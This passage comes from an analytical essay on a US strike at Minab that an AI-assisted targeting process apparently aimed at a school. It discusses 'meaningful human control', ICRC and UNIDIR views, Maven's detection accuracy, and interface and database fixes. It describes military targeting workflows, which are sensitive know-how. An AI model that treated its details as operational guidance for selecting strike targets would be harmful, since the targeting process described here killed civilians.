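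Those demonstrations show the product in general, and the Pentagon has not published the screens used for the Minab strike. It is not publicly known whether software proposed this target, whether the officers could see how old the images were, or how long they looked. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. Without these details, blaming a particular button or layout for the strike would be guesswork.

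If the account of the 2019 note is correct, the note was missing from the target database, so no display drawing on that database could have shown it. According to Semafor, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the label without recent images to compare with older ones. They could have rejected the target, but they are not known to have seen anything that gave them a reason to.

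### Whether approving a recommendation is control

Diplomats and lawyers were debating human control over weapons long before Minab. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" for decisions to use lethal force, and states at UN talks in Geneva broadly agree that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons. Puscas (2022) points out in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a system that finds a target but leaves the decision to an operator isn't autonomous in itself. Requiring a person's final approval may therefore take a system out of that category without showing that the person has much control.

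Puscas, a researcher at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, treats the interface as a means of control. Operators use it to monitor a system and override it, especially when events on the ground no longer match the plan. But it gives them control only if they can achieve their goals with it and have had enough training, and AI makes both conditions harder to meet. Panels that explain the AI may help, but they add complexity, which can also weaken control.

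*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), combines a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel with the ICRC's own observations. Holland Michel describes software that merges many steps of analysis, each of which once involved a person, into a single output. The user's role may then be "reduced to either approving or negating a proposed plan", and the only real decision left is whether to trust the system.

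The ICRC doesn't oppose software that assists commanders, since it can help them meet their legal duty to assess the information available to them. But it holds that users must be able to understand the output, challenge it and check it against another source, with enough time to deliberate. An officer who relies on one system's output alone to judge whether a building is a lawful target is unlikely to meet that duty. By this standard, approving a recommendation counts as control when the officer has an independent way to find out if it is wrong.

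Some academics doubt that this is achievable. Puscas cites Schwarz, who considers talk of control misleading once systems do much of the decision-making, because it assumes that the machine is a tool and its users keep full agency. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) also see a problem deeper than a single mistake. In contrast, Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) places Minab in a series of American errors, including a 2015 strike in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians. If Crootof is right, concentrating on the software could understate the Pentagon's responsibility.

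The military's main reply is that people make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that US forces used advanced AI tools to help pick targets and insisted that humans approved the strike, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, also held commanders responsible, saying there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

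Cooper's reply addresses responsibility better than control. An approval shows who is responsible for a strike, but not whether that person had any chance of discovering that the target was a school. Armies could measure that chance before an operation by planting known schools and hospitals among the proposed targets and counting how many the reviewers reject. Rejecting 19 out of 20 would support the claim of human control much better than a signature does, whereas rejecting only two would mean that the human approval was little more than a formality.

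### Limits that design can remove

Better interface design can remove a limit when the system already has the information the commander is missing, or when the commander has something to say but the interface provides no way to say it. Removing other limits takes more people, better data or a second source.

| Limit | What would help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden plan would suit a changed aim | Line stating when it becomes the best plan | Plans the software never generated |
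| A summary leaves out the age of the evidence | Date beside the conclusion | Someone has to react to it |
| A reply can't carry a doubt | "Hold until checked" button and free text | Someone has to do the check |
| Too many targets for the time available | More reviewers, or fewer strikes | Emergencies that leave only seconds |
| A fact is in an unconnected database | Connecting the databases | Facts that nobody recorded |
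| The software fails to detect something | Second sensor, checks of discarded images | Errors that both sources share |

The time limit is partly a choice. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds. A half-hour check of each target by one person would take 500 hours in total, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. They wouldn't have to do it on the day, because Central Command reviewed targets before the war began. Finding those 63 people may be the difficulty. Shanahan described targeting as a career field that declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and he could barely find people for such jobs as early as 2017. The ICRC says that armies can also slow down, and that "tactical patience" is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

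Missing data has to be fixed in the databases behind the display. At least two US intelligence databases have never been linked to the main target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. Some targeting experts suggest that software could automatically compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. This seems an unusually good use of AI, because an analyst can check a false alarm in a few minutes, while missing a school is far more serious. The software would also have to work for places that no public map shows correctly.

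The software's errors are the hardest to see, because when it misses an object, nothing on the screen marks the omission. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data reported in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. Newer models are probably better, but any model will miss some objects.

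People can reveal such errors by checking a random sample of what the software discarded. Suppose it marks 10,000 images as empty, and analysts look at 200 of them and find vehicles in four. That is 2 per cent, so about 200 of the 10,000 probably contain vehicles, though with a sample this small the true number could be from about 50 to 500. The commander still doesn't know where those vehicles are. But instead of a clear road, the display can show "no vehicles detected, but about 2% of images marked empty contain vehicles", and a commander about to send fuel trucks down that road can ask for a scout.
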